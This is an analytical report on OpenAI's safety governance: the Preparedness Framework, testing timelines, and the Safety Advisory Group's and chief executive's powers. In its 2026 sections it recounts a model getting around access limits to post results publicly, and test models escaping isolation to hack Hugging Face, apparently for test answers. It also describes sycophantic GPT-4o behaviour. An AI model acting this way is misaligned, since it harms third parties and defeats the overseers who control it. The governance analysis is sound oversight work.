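Four months after GPT-4o, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. Kahn and colleagues reported that many staff thought it was not ready and that Altman pushed for a quick launch, partly to impress investors in a funding round. Teams under Murati objected but were overruled, according to one source.

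Some staff thought o1 was not safe enough and performed too inconsistently, and many of Murati's teams felt that nobody had really shaped it into a product. Because the objections were partly about quality, the episode is weaker evidence of a safety failure than the GPT-4o launch. Unlike GPT-4o's testers, these staff apparently had formed a view of the model before its release and were overruled, so if anything went wrong, the problem was the decision rather than the length of the tests.

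Two members of the board's Safety and Security Committee, Zico Kolter and former US National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone, also responded to Fortune's questions about o1. They said that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. The part of their statement that Fortune published did not address the reported objections. Their statement is at least public evidence that the committee took a position on the o1 launch, and there is no such evidence for GPT-4o.

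### From months to days

On 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released a stronger reasoning model called o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut its testing time. Eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers, told the newspaper they had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing. One current tester called the new pace "reckless" and said this was the time for more caution, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

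TechBriefly reported that some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities came to light only after two months, which is the best argument for long testing in these reports. A team with one week would have missed them unless it already knew where to look. By 2025 OpenAI knew more about where to look, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the shorter schedule, but a new model can also have abilities that no earlier one had.

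"Months to days" probably overstates the change, because the figures measure different things. The eight people were describing their own time with a model. GPT-4o had only about a week of Preparedness tests, but red teamers had been working on early versions for about ten weeks before the launch. Six months of testing did not guarantee control over GPT-4 either, since Microsoft was running it in India before the two companies' joint board had reviewed it. There is less doubt that testing time fell. METR, an independent evaluator that tests OpenAI's models, said on the record that it had less time with o3 than with o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

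OpenAI responded that it had become more efficient, mainly by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Automation can shorten some tests. The hacking exercises for GPT-4o came to 1,720 attempts, and software can run and grade most of those at the same time, so adding computers reduces the number of days needed. Automation does less to speed up tests that need people. To measure how much GPT-4o helps with biological weapons, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet alone or with versions of the model, and such a trial takes as long as its participants need. Automation is also better at repeating known tests than at noticing a danger that nobody has written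 a test for.

The Financial Times also found a gap in the kinds of tests OpenAI ran. The company had promised to test for misuse, for example by fine-tuning a model on biological data to see how dangerous it could become. According to The Decoder's summary, it had done this only for older and less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model from early 2025, mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o but gave no such results for newer models. The company replied that there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and was open about its methods.

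Fine-tuning needs special data and outside experts, so skipping it saves time. The missing fine-tuning is also the more serious complaint, because the 2023 framework, still in force that day, required testers to fine-tune models for the misuse in question. OpenAI published the 2025 framework, without that requirement, four days later. The shorter schedule broke no rule, because no rule set a minimum number of days for testing. But the missing fine-tuning seems to conflict with the 2023 framework, unless OpenAI had decided that the newer models did not need it.

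The weakness in o3's release process was the testing, and whoever set the schedule was responsible for that. The reports describe less thorough testing but do not identify a dangerous ability that it missed. By then the Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch, but there is no public sign that it did so to give testers more time.

### Testing an earlier version

Testers can gain time by working on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, while training continues. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that this was bad practice because the company then releases a model that differs from the one it tested. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

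Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text and other data. They then spend weeks or months on post-training, in which they teach it to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and use tools. Late changes in post-training can alter what the model is able to do and how readily it does those things. According to Fortune's source, the post-training team was still refining o1 after the preview came out, so there was no final version to test at launch.

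OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o show how much a model can change before release. An early version correctly refused to identify people by their voices in 83% of test cases, and the released version did so in 98%. On questions about sensitive traits, such as a speaker's accent, accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. A tester who saw only the early version would have been too pessimistic about these risks. Changes can also make a model less safe, as when an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively agreeable and OpenAI withdrew it three days later (FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025)).

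An early checkpoint's test score is still good evidence about the released model if it is far enough below the danger threshold that later training could not close the gap. GPT-4o's hacking score was so low that no plausible gain would have raised it to the high level, but the margin for persuasion was less clear. The possible gain from later training is a guess, and it gets harder to estimate as post-training becomes more powerful.

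Testing the final version was especially important under the 2023 framework because its limit on releases applied to the risk score after safeguards, and many safeguards are produced late in post-training. Tests on an earlier checkpoint could measure how dangerous the underlying model was, but not whether the finished safeguards worked.

The practical compromise is to run the slow tests on a checkpoint, repeat the quick automated ones on the final model, and investigate if the two sets of results differ. OpenAI has done something close to this. The *o3-mini system card* separates the evaluations run on an earlier version from those run on the final model. This labelling lets outsiders judge the risk for themselves. It takes the company very little work, and it would have resolved some of the questions about GPT-4o.

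### The launches of 2026

There appears to be no public figure for how long anyone tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it around the start of September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in cybersecurity, so its testing time would be more interesting than those of GPT-4o and o3, which the public learned only because employees and testers talked to reporters.

A count of testing days would also be harder to interpret than it was in 2024. OpenAI said its AI agents now produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work, according to Fortune (2026). If agents speed up testing by a similar amount, a week of testing in 2026 includes far more work than a week in 2024. But they also speed up the development of new models, so there is more to test.

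Newer models are also harder to test because they can work on a task for a long time without help. If a worrying behaviour appears only on the second day of a task, even many short tests will miss it, so a test has to run for two days. OpenAI met a version of this problem in mid-2026 with a long-running model that it was using internally. After restricting access and adding new tests and monitoring, OpenAI wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and concluded that testing before release must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a model.

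That is a reasonable conclusion, but it means some testing happens while people are already using the model. The SAG and the chief executive then have to decide on less evidence, and safety depends more on whether someone will withdraw the model if monitoring reveals a problem. Tests before release can still stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned release because of safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), so at least in that case the results came in before the launch date.

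## Which releases must pass through the process

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the chief executive and the board can hold back a release only if somebody brings it to them. In 2022 Microsoft ran GPT-4 in India without first going to its joint safety board with OpenAI, so whatever powers that board had made no difference. The rules on which models and uses need review therefore matter as much as the rules on who decides, and OpenAI has changed the rules on what needs review a good deal since 2023.

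### From "models" to covered deployments

The 2023 framework did not list which releases needed review. Its limits applied to "models" in general, and its retesting rule applied to any large growth in effective compute. On paper, it covered every model and training run at the company, so nobody had to argue that a particular model was in scope. The framework was less clear about what should happen when OpenAI slightly altered a model, as it often does, and whether the new version could keep the old one's rating.

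It was also unclear whether the process covered internal use. In a footnote, OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact" and development as activities that enhance the technology. A finished model that employees use for their own jobs fits neither definition well.

The 2025 framework introduced the covered deployment. This is any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a High or Critical threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

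- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) that substantially extends what AI can do, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use
- any significant change in the conditions of use of an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, if the old reports no longer fit
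- updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one) with unexpectedly large gains in capability

Suppose OpenAI has released a model with High biological capability under safeguards that the SAG accepted. A cheaper version offered to the same customers under the same safeguards would normally need no new review, because the existing Safeguards Report would still apply. If OpenAI then let customers fine-tune the cheaper version, the report would no longer apply, and the change would be a covered deployment even though the model was the same. OpenAI also says that a model derived from one below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly.

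When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides. This rule is sensible, but it works only if someone recognizes that the case is unclear. A product team that feels sure its model is out of scope would have no reason to ask the SAG.

The fourth example is also partly circular, because staff need to test an update to find out whether its capabilities have jumped, but the framework requires the tests only if the update is covered. OpenAI could avoid this by running its quick automated tests on every update, and it may well do so, but the framework doesn't require it.

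Some laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its companion document on legal requirements, follows those thresholds, but the Preparedness Framework does not. A computation threshold is fairly easy to check, but it can miss a small model that is unusually capable. The Preparedness Framework bases its scope on capability, which is what matters, but it leaves that judgment to the company that wants to release the model.

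### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, one day before it published the 2025 framework, so the 2023 rules still applied. It released the model without a system card. Shaokyi Amdo, an OpenAI spokesperson, told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card.

There was a reasonable case for this. OpenAI already offered o1, which was better at difficult reasoning, and it released o3 two days later with a system card. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke argued that it offered no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3. But o3 was not yet out on 14 April, so the fair comparison is with o1.

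OpenAI had also advertised that GPT-4.1 solved about 55% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told TechCrunch that gains like these made a safety report more important. Coding skill is also relevant to cyberattacks and to models that do AI research by themselves, two dangers that the 2023 framework tracked.

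OpenAI may have reviewed GPT-4.1 even though it published no system card. The 2023 framework called for a score before any deployment, whether or not the model was at the frontier, and OpenAI may have kept the score internal. In May 2025 it published GPT-4.1's results on ordinary safety tests, such as resistance to jailbreaks, on a web page, but those tests do not cover the framework's categories.

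GPT-4.1 was probably not dangerous in the framework's sense, since OpenAI had rated o1 no higher than medium four months earlier, but the precedent is more worrying. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", so what the public sees now depends partly on OpenAI's own judgment of whether a model is a frontier model and whether its release is major. If a model has no system card, outsiders cannot tell whether it passed a review or never had one.

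### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI also changes the models inside ChatGPT without renaming them. By its own count, it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. One of these, fully rolled out on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

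OpenAI had reviewed the update before launch. Automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had data from the user trial but none to support the testers' concern. The company launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

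OpenAI traced the fault partly to a reward it had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial had a similar bias, because people often like being agreed with. The expert testers were the only part of the review that did not depend on what users enjoyed in the moment.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could make these changes quickly because the model ran on OpenAI's servers.

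The Preparedness Framework had no bearing on this update, because the update brought no jump in dangerous capabilities and flattery was not a tracked category. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the framework ten days earlier, but keeping it would probably not have helped. The persuasion tests for GPT-4o measured whether the model could change people's political opinions, while the problem with the update was that the model agreed with opinions people already had.

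OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, naming hallucination (confidently inventing facts), deception, reliability and personality. It said it would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, offer some users an optional early test phase, and announce even subtle updates.

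This was a concession, since it gives testers' unease a formal weight that it lacked in April. But OpenAI made the promise in a blog post and did not name who would do the blocking, whereas the 2025 framework specifies who recommends and who decides. Outsiders do not know who can block an ordinary update, though such updates reach far more people than most new models do.

### Models that only OpenAI uses

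The 2025 framework gives more weight to internal use than its predecessor did, but its requirements are uneven across risk categories. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For a model rated High in biology and chemistry, it must have safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For a model rated High in AI self-improvement, the framework requires only security controls, although a model that speeds up AI research does most of that work inside the company.

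Two episodes in the summer of 2026 tested these rules. The first involved the long-running model that OpenAI had to restrict after some employees had used it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service. The model got around the restrictions on outside access and published the results on a public website instead. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other participants in a public contest had already seen it, and six record-setting entries cited it.

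The harm was slight, and the leaked idea was apparently a good one, but an unreleased OpenAI model had acted on the outside world against its instructions. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI credits its recovery to having limited and monitored the model's use from the start.

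#### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The next day it disclosed a much worse incident, which happened while it was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in an isolated environment (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

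According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity. Anthropic and Meta later reported that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

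The 2025 framework did not clearly require the SAG to review such a test before it ran. The prototype was never meant for public release, so it was not a frontier model planned for external deployment. It was arguably a significant agent deployed only internally, and the SAG could have ruled that it was, but testing a model is not obviously the same as deploying it. Under the framework, OpenAI is also supposed to bring a model under review during development if forecasts suggest that it may pose a severe risk by then. This safeguard depends on an accurate forecast, and the forecast for the prototype was wrong. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do and so was not monitoring it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

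A deeper problem is that testing always comes before the SAG's review, because the SAG reviews test results. As is usual in tests of dangerous skills, OpenAI ran these models with fewer refusals and without its product filters, so they were least restrained at a stage before the SAG's review. The SAG and the board's committee were due to consider the incident under the framework only after OpenAI had finished investigating.

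Employees' everyday use of frontier models was better protected than the tests were. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the main training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. The framework has a similar gap because it focuses mainly on models being prepared for release to users.

### Review before internal use

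After the incident, OpenAI paused some training, tightened the isolation of its research systems and widened its monitoring. By August it required monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers, a large amount for a company that is usually short of computing power.

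OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the current process into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees may use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees may then use it with access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI uses what the monitors flag during this period as part of the evidence for a public release.

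This fills most of the gap for internal use, because a model now needs a review before it reaches employees, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. It does less for tests like the one in July, which happen during research, before a model's first review. For those, OpenAI relies on isolation, monitoring and automatic pauses. In September, the isolation failed again when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. Monitors caught it, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, counts at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments.

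OpenAI seems to accept that review should start earlier. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that a developer should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. For now OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

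Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers, draws a similar lesson in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. OpenAI never meant to release the July prototype, so there was no finished version to test.

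A fixed waiting period would be simpler. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a developer register each new version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. This rule would set a minimum testing time, which neither of OpenAI's frameworks does. It would not have prevented the July incident, because it allows safety testing from the first day.

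Like OpenAI's framework, the proposal also has to settle which models it covers. It would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and the developer would make that judgment first. Annawang proposes penalizing a developer that says a model is not covered and later finds that it is. OpenAI's rules include no such penalty.

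## What the Safety Advisory Group can and cannot do

When a release comes up for review, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI describes as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". The group decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, and can send staff back for more evidence. It only advises on whether to release a model, and the chief executive can decide without waiting for its advice.

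### Members, terms and the chair

The chief executive, or a delegate, appoints the group's chair and every member. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would do this "in consultation with" the board, as it did for other important jobs, but it dropped those words in 2025. The directors never had a veto over the names, so they lost no formal power. But through consultation they learned who was in the group and had a chance to ask why an awkward member was leaving.

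Members serve for a year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI reasonably wants some members to stay for continuity and others to bring a fresh view, but a member who wants a second year depends on the person whose launches the group reviews. Neither version of the framework protects members from removal during the year or stops them from judging safeguards that their own teams built.

The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". OpenAI set no quorum, voting rule or minimum size. If four of five members thought a model's safeguards were too weak and the chair disagreed, the chair could still send leadership a favourable recommendation, and no rule would require the chair to mention their objections.

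Who chairs the group therefore matters a good deal, but neither framework names the chair. The only publicly named chair appears to be Sandhini Agarwal, who held the role in April 2025. OpenAI expects the role to rotate, so someone else may hold it now. Outsiders cannot tell whether the group's membership has changed since December 2023.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
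| Term | Yearly rotation, reappointment possible | One year, reappointment possible |
| Final say within the group | Chair | Chair |
| Pausing a release or development | "Last resort", but "potentially necessary" | Not among the SAG's listed options |
| Who receives a recommendation | Leadership, with a copy to the board and the Preparedness team | Leadership |
| What other staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request, with limits |
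| Emergency drills | SAG calls for them at least yearly | No longer a priority |
| Leadership may decide without the SAG | Yes | Yes |

The most important of these changes is probably that the board no longer automatically gets a copy of the group's warnings. Under the 2023 rules, the directors would have seen a warning even if the chief executive rejected it. Now they have to know about a warning before they can ask for it.

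### Deciding without the group

Both versions state that the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning that it cannot hold up a launch by delaying its recommendation, because leadership may decide without one. OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since otherwise a small group of staff could block a launch through slowness or deadlock without arguing that the model was dangerous. But the rule also means that the SAG cannot insist on more time. When the Preparedness team warned it in 2024 that there would be little time to analyse GPT-4o's results, the SAG had no power to move the launch date.

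The 2023 rules also let the Preparedness team ask the SAG to handle a report of a sudden risk urgently, while the chair coordinated an immediate response with leadership. The 2025 wording is nearly the same, but it says "we" can ask, without specifying which team. Neither version sets a deadline or lets the chair suspend a release in the meantime. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the kind of emergency OpenAI had in mind, but the company planned to bring it to the SAG only after finishing its investigation.

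OpenAI has since proposed a much stronger check on training. Under its September 2026 guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case for a frontier training run, and any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*, 2026). The reviewers would include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for a run would also be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had begun to carry out the recommendations.

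If that works as described, one head of safety could stop a training run, while the whole SAG cannot stop a release. It is somewhat unclear from the guidelines how firm a veto would be, since all of these managers ultimately work for the chief executive. Still, a company would have to persuade a manager who holds a veto, which it does not have to do with an adviser.

### A persuasion case from report to launch

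In OpenAI's 2023 example of a model rated high in persuasion, two limits apply once the SAG's chair accepts the Preparedness team's evidence. OpenAI may not proceed with deploying the model without protections, and it must secure the model against thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups.

The SAG agrees to a plan for bringing the rating down to medium, leadership approves it, and the directors let the decision stand. The SAG then works with the Preparedness and Security teams to put the basic protections in place, and OpenAI releases the model once tests and, if possible, an outside audit confirm that the protections work.

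In both this example and the one about hacking, the testers, advisers, chief executive and board all see the same danger, which is the easy case. OpenAI gave no example in which the chair doubts the evidence or the chief executive thinks the SAG is too cautious.

The two examples also differ on when the limits take effect. In the persuasion case they apply once the chair accepts the evidence, before leadership has agreed. In the hacking case they apply after the SAG and the chief executive have both agreed. Under the first version, the chair could stop a deployment, at least for a few days, just by accepting a test result. OpenAI more likely meant the second, since elsewhere in the same document leadership decides whether to change a model's rating. The 2025 framework has no such examples.

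In the nearest real case, GPT-4o was already on sale when a researcher found that it might be high in persuasion. OpenAI blamed a flaw in the test for the result, and has never said whether the SAG considered it.

### Whether a model has crossed a threshold

Under the 2025 framework, the SAG judges both what a model can do and the protections around it. To assess what the model can do, staff run automated tests. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, called an indicative threshold, and a model that reaches it may have High or Critical capability. The results go into the Capabilities Report.

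The SAG can then conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below the warning marks, it can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend nothing further. It can instead ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

Read strictly, these options allow a finding of "not crossed" only for a model that stayed below the marks, so a model that reached one should get either the higher rating or a deep dive. But OpenAI also wrote that the finding reflects "holistic judgment", including about how sound the tests were. This lets the SAG dismiss a score that reached a mark on the grounds that the test was flawed. Sometimes that will be correct, and a deep dive would be the way to establish it.

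OpenAI explains in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score on them does not prove a model has it. For example, a model that does very badly at finding mistakes in descriptions of laboratory work is unlikely to be much use to a would-be poisoner. A model that does well may still be unable to guide a novice through months of practical work, and only a slow and expensive study with real people would show whether it can.

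### High by default

OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that "out of an abundance of caution" it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

Biology was the first area in which OpenAI rated a model High. The company warned in June 2025 that its coming models might pose biological risks, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, with that rating, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. OpenAI applied the safeguards for High even though it had no conclusive evidence that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

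Cybersecurity followed a similar course. On one set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI told Axios that it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The model's release later led to a legal dispute.

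This practice means that the safeguards apply unless a team shows that the model is safe. It also counts in favour of an in-house group, because a group that only wanted to please the chief executive could have cited the missing evidence and chosen the lower rating.

It is weaker evidence that the SAG would oppose a launch. Models rated High can be released with safeguards, and OpenAI released all of these models. The SAG's caution over o1 in 2024 restricted OpenAI even less, because o1 stayed at medium and the rules allowed release at that level.

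Precaution also has a drawback. If every new flagship model is rated High by default, the rating no longer separates a model that testers believe can help a novice build a weapon from one for which they could not rule this out. OpenAI then has less reason to run a study to tell them apart, because the result would not change the safeguards. Precautionary Critical ratings are far more burdensome, since they require safeguards during development as well, as GPT-6 Astra did.

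### Whether the safeguards are enough

Because so many models are at High, the SAG's judgment about the safeguards matters most. It considers how capable the model is, the ways it could lead to severe harm, the evidence in the Safeguards Report that each safeguard works, and what other companies' models already make possible. If the SAG is confident in the safeguards, it can recommend release. Otherwise, it can ask for more testing of them, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release.

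The list does not include a plain "do not release this." A finding that the safeguards are insufficient has nearly the same effect, because OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until they are sufficient. But the SAG is supposed to propose a way forward along with that finding.

The framework also tells the SAG to prefer measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Suppose OpenAI wants to sell a model with High hacking ability to anyone with a credit card, and testers find that people whose accounts it closes can open new ones. The SAG could recommend postponing the launch, but checking customers' identities or starting with security firms that OpenAI already knows would be more targeted. Either measure would address the weakness and let most of the launch go ahead.

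There is a good argument for this approach, since advisers who answer every problem with a delay are soon ignored, and a narrow fix is often better. The objection is that the cost to the business gets counted twice, once when the SAG chooses what to recommend and again when the chief executive decides whether to accept it. The SAG is the only part of the process that could make the safety case without weighing it against the cost to the business. In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged to the SAG that a pause might be necessary. In 2025 it kept the advice about disruption but dropped that acknowledgment, though it still requires a halt to development of Critical models until it has worked out suitable safeguards.

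### When a rival has already released one

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to existing danger. If another company's model will readily coach a novice in making a pathogen, people who want that help can use that model, so strict refusals in ChatGPT protect fewer people than before while still inconveniencing honest biologists. On this reasoning, OpenAI allows itself to lower the safeguards it requires after a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.

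OpenAI must meet three conditions. The overall risk of severe harm must not meaningfully rise, OpenAI must announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that, under this clause, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. That is possible, but the clause is about lowering protections and does not permit OpenAI to drop them.

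If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the requirement to stay ahead of it with very weak safeguards of its own. The main protection is therefore the limit on overall risk, which depends on OpenAI's estimate of its own contribution. OpenAI could easily underestimate that contribution, since a low estimate would be convenient. A second source of dangerous help can add risk even when one already exists, particularly if it is more capable or reaches many more people. If several companies in turn each judge their own addition to be small, the total may still be significant.

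OpenAI does not appear to have publicly announced any use of the clause. It may not need to use it, because the SAG already considers other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI set no requirement to disclose that judgment. The SAG could accept somewhat weaker protections for a particular release partly because a rival's model is already available, without anyone regarding this as a change in the required level. A strict reader of the framework would say that the required level had changed and that the three conditions therefore apply, and the SAG would be the body to raise that objection.

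### Expert advice and independence

The strongest reason to keep such a group inside the company is that its members know the models. They can question the people who ran a test, look at unpublished results and suggest a repair that an outsider would not think of. They can also do this quickly, without negotiating over trade secrets. When its members lack knowledge of a subject such as virology, the SAG may, but need not, ask independent experts for an opinion. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a separate Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners, who would bring outside expertise to its teams. OpenAI did not present the council as a check on releases.

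The SAG also produces a written record. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. A chief executive who overrules a written warning leaves evidence that a director, a regulator or a court could later read. Before 2023 the directors struggled to find out which GPT-4 features a safety board had approved. Legal requirements have since made the record more useful. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The SAG's recommendations inform this document.

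The case against this arrangement is mostly about incentives. The chief executive chooses the members, decides whether they return and can act without them, and some members may run the teams whose work is under review. In 2025 Agarwal both chaired the group and was responsible for choosing safeguards, which put the best-informed person in the chair but also left Agarwal to judge Agarwal's own work. Members have little to protect them if they oppose a large launch because of an uncertain danger, though this doesn't mean that they shade their advice.

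OpenAI seems to rely on the board's Safety and Security Committee, rather than the SAG, for independence. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, the SAG makes recommendations to leadership, while the committee can delay a release. This division of labour is reasonable as long as the SAG's warnings reach the committee, but under the 2025 framework they no longer do so automatically.

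There is no public record of the SAG recommending against a release. OpenAI has not disclosed what the group advised before GPT-4o, and it is unclear what part, if any, the group played when the company dropped a planned release in September 2026. The lack of a record is weak evidence of whether the SAG has ever objected. OpenAI publishes its reasons for major releases that go ahead, so advice that stopped a model early could easily stay private, and the public would learn of advice that leadership rejected only if OpenAI mentioned it or someone leaked it. OpenAI could fix most of this by adding a line to each system card stating what the SAG recommended and whether its members were unanimous, which would reveal nothing useful to competitors.

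## The chief executive's final decision

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate. The 2023 framework called this person "the default decision-maker on all decisions". The 2025 version states more explicitly that Leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to release a model and whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

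The framework gives the decision to the chief executive alone, who may consult a leadership team but does not have to. Early press coverage was slightly less clear. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) led with the directors' power to hold a model back, and the copy of the story in The Edge Singapore said that Sam Altman and his leadership team could decide on a release.

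### Beyond releases

The chief executive's say extends well past launches. In both versions, the board may reverse any of the decisions below.

| Decision | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Leadership, if the risk after safeguards is medium or below | Leadership, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Rating a model | Leadership, on the SAG's advice | SAG makes the finding, leadership has the final say |
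| Accepting the remaining risk | No separate decision, because the score settled it | Leadership |
| Staff and money for the safety work | No specific rule | Leadership |
| Outside audits | Leadership, on the SAG's advice | OpenAI decides case by case |
| Changing the framework | Leadership, on the SAG's advice | Leadership, on the SAG's advice |

Leadership can also influence a release decision through its control of the budget. The SAG can ask for a long laboratory study of whether a model helps novices make a weapon, but leadership has to pay for it. Rejecting a warning leaves a written record, but a study that is never funded can't produce a warning. However, the little public evidence suggests that money hasn't been the constraint, since the complaint about GPT-4o's testing was about time.

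### Who has held the delegated decision

OpenAI does not appear to have named anyone as the chief executive's delegate for releases. The best candidate from the reporting is Mira Murati, the chief technology officer until September 2024. According to Fortune, she had granted earlier requests for delay but refused to move GPT-4o's date, as someone with delegated authority would. But Altman reportedly got the quick release of o1 he wanted over her teams' objections, which suggests he could override any authority she had.

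In 2026 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, spoke for the company when it called off a launch. Jain may have made the decision or only explained it.

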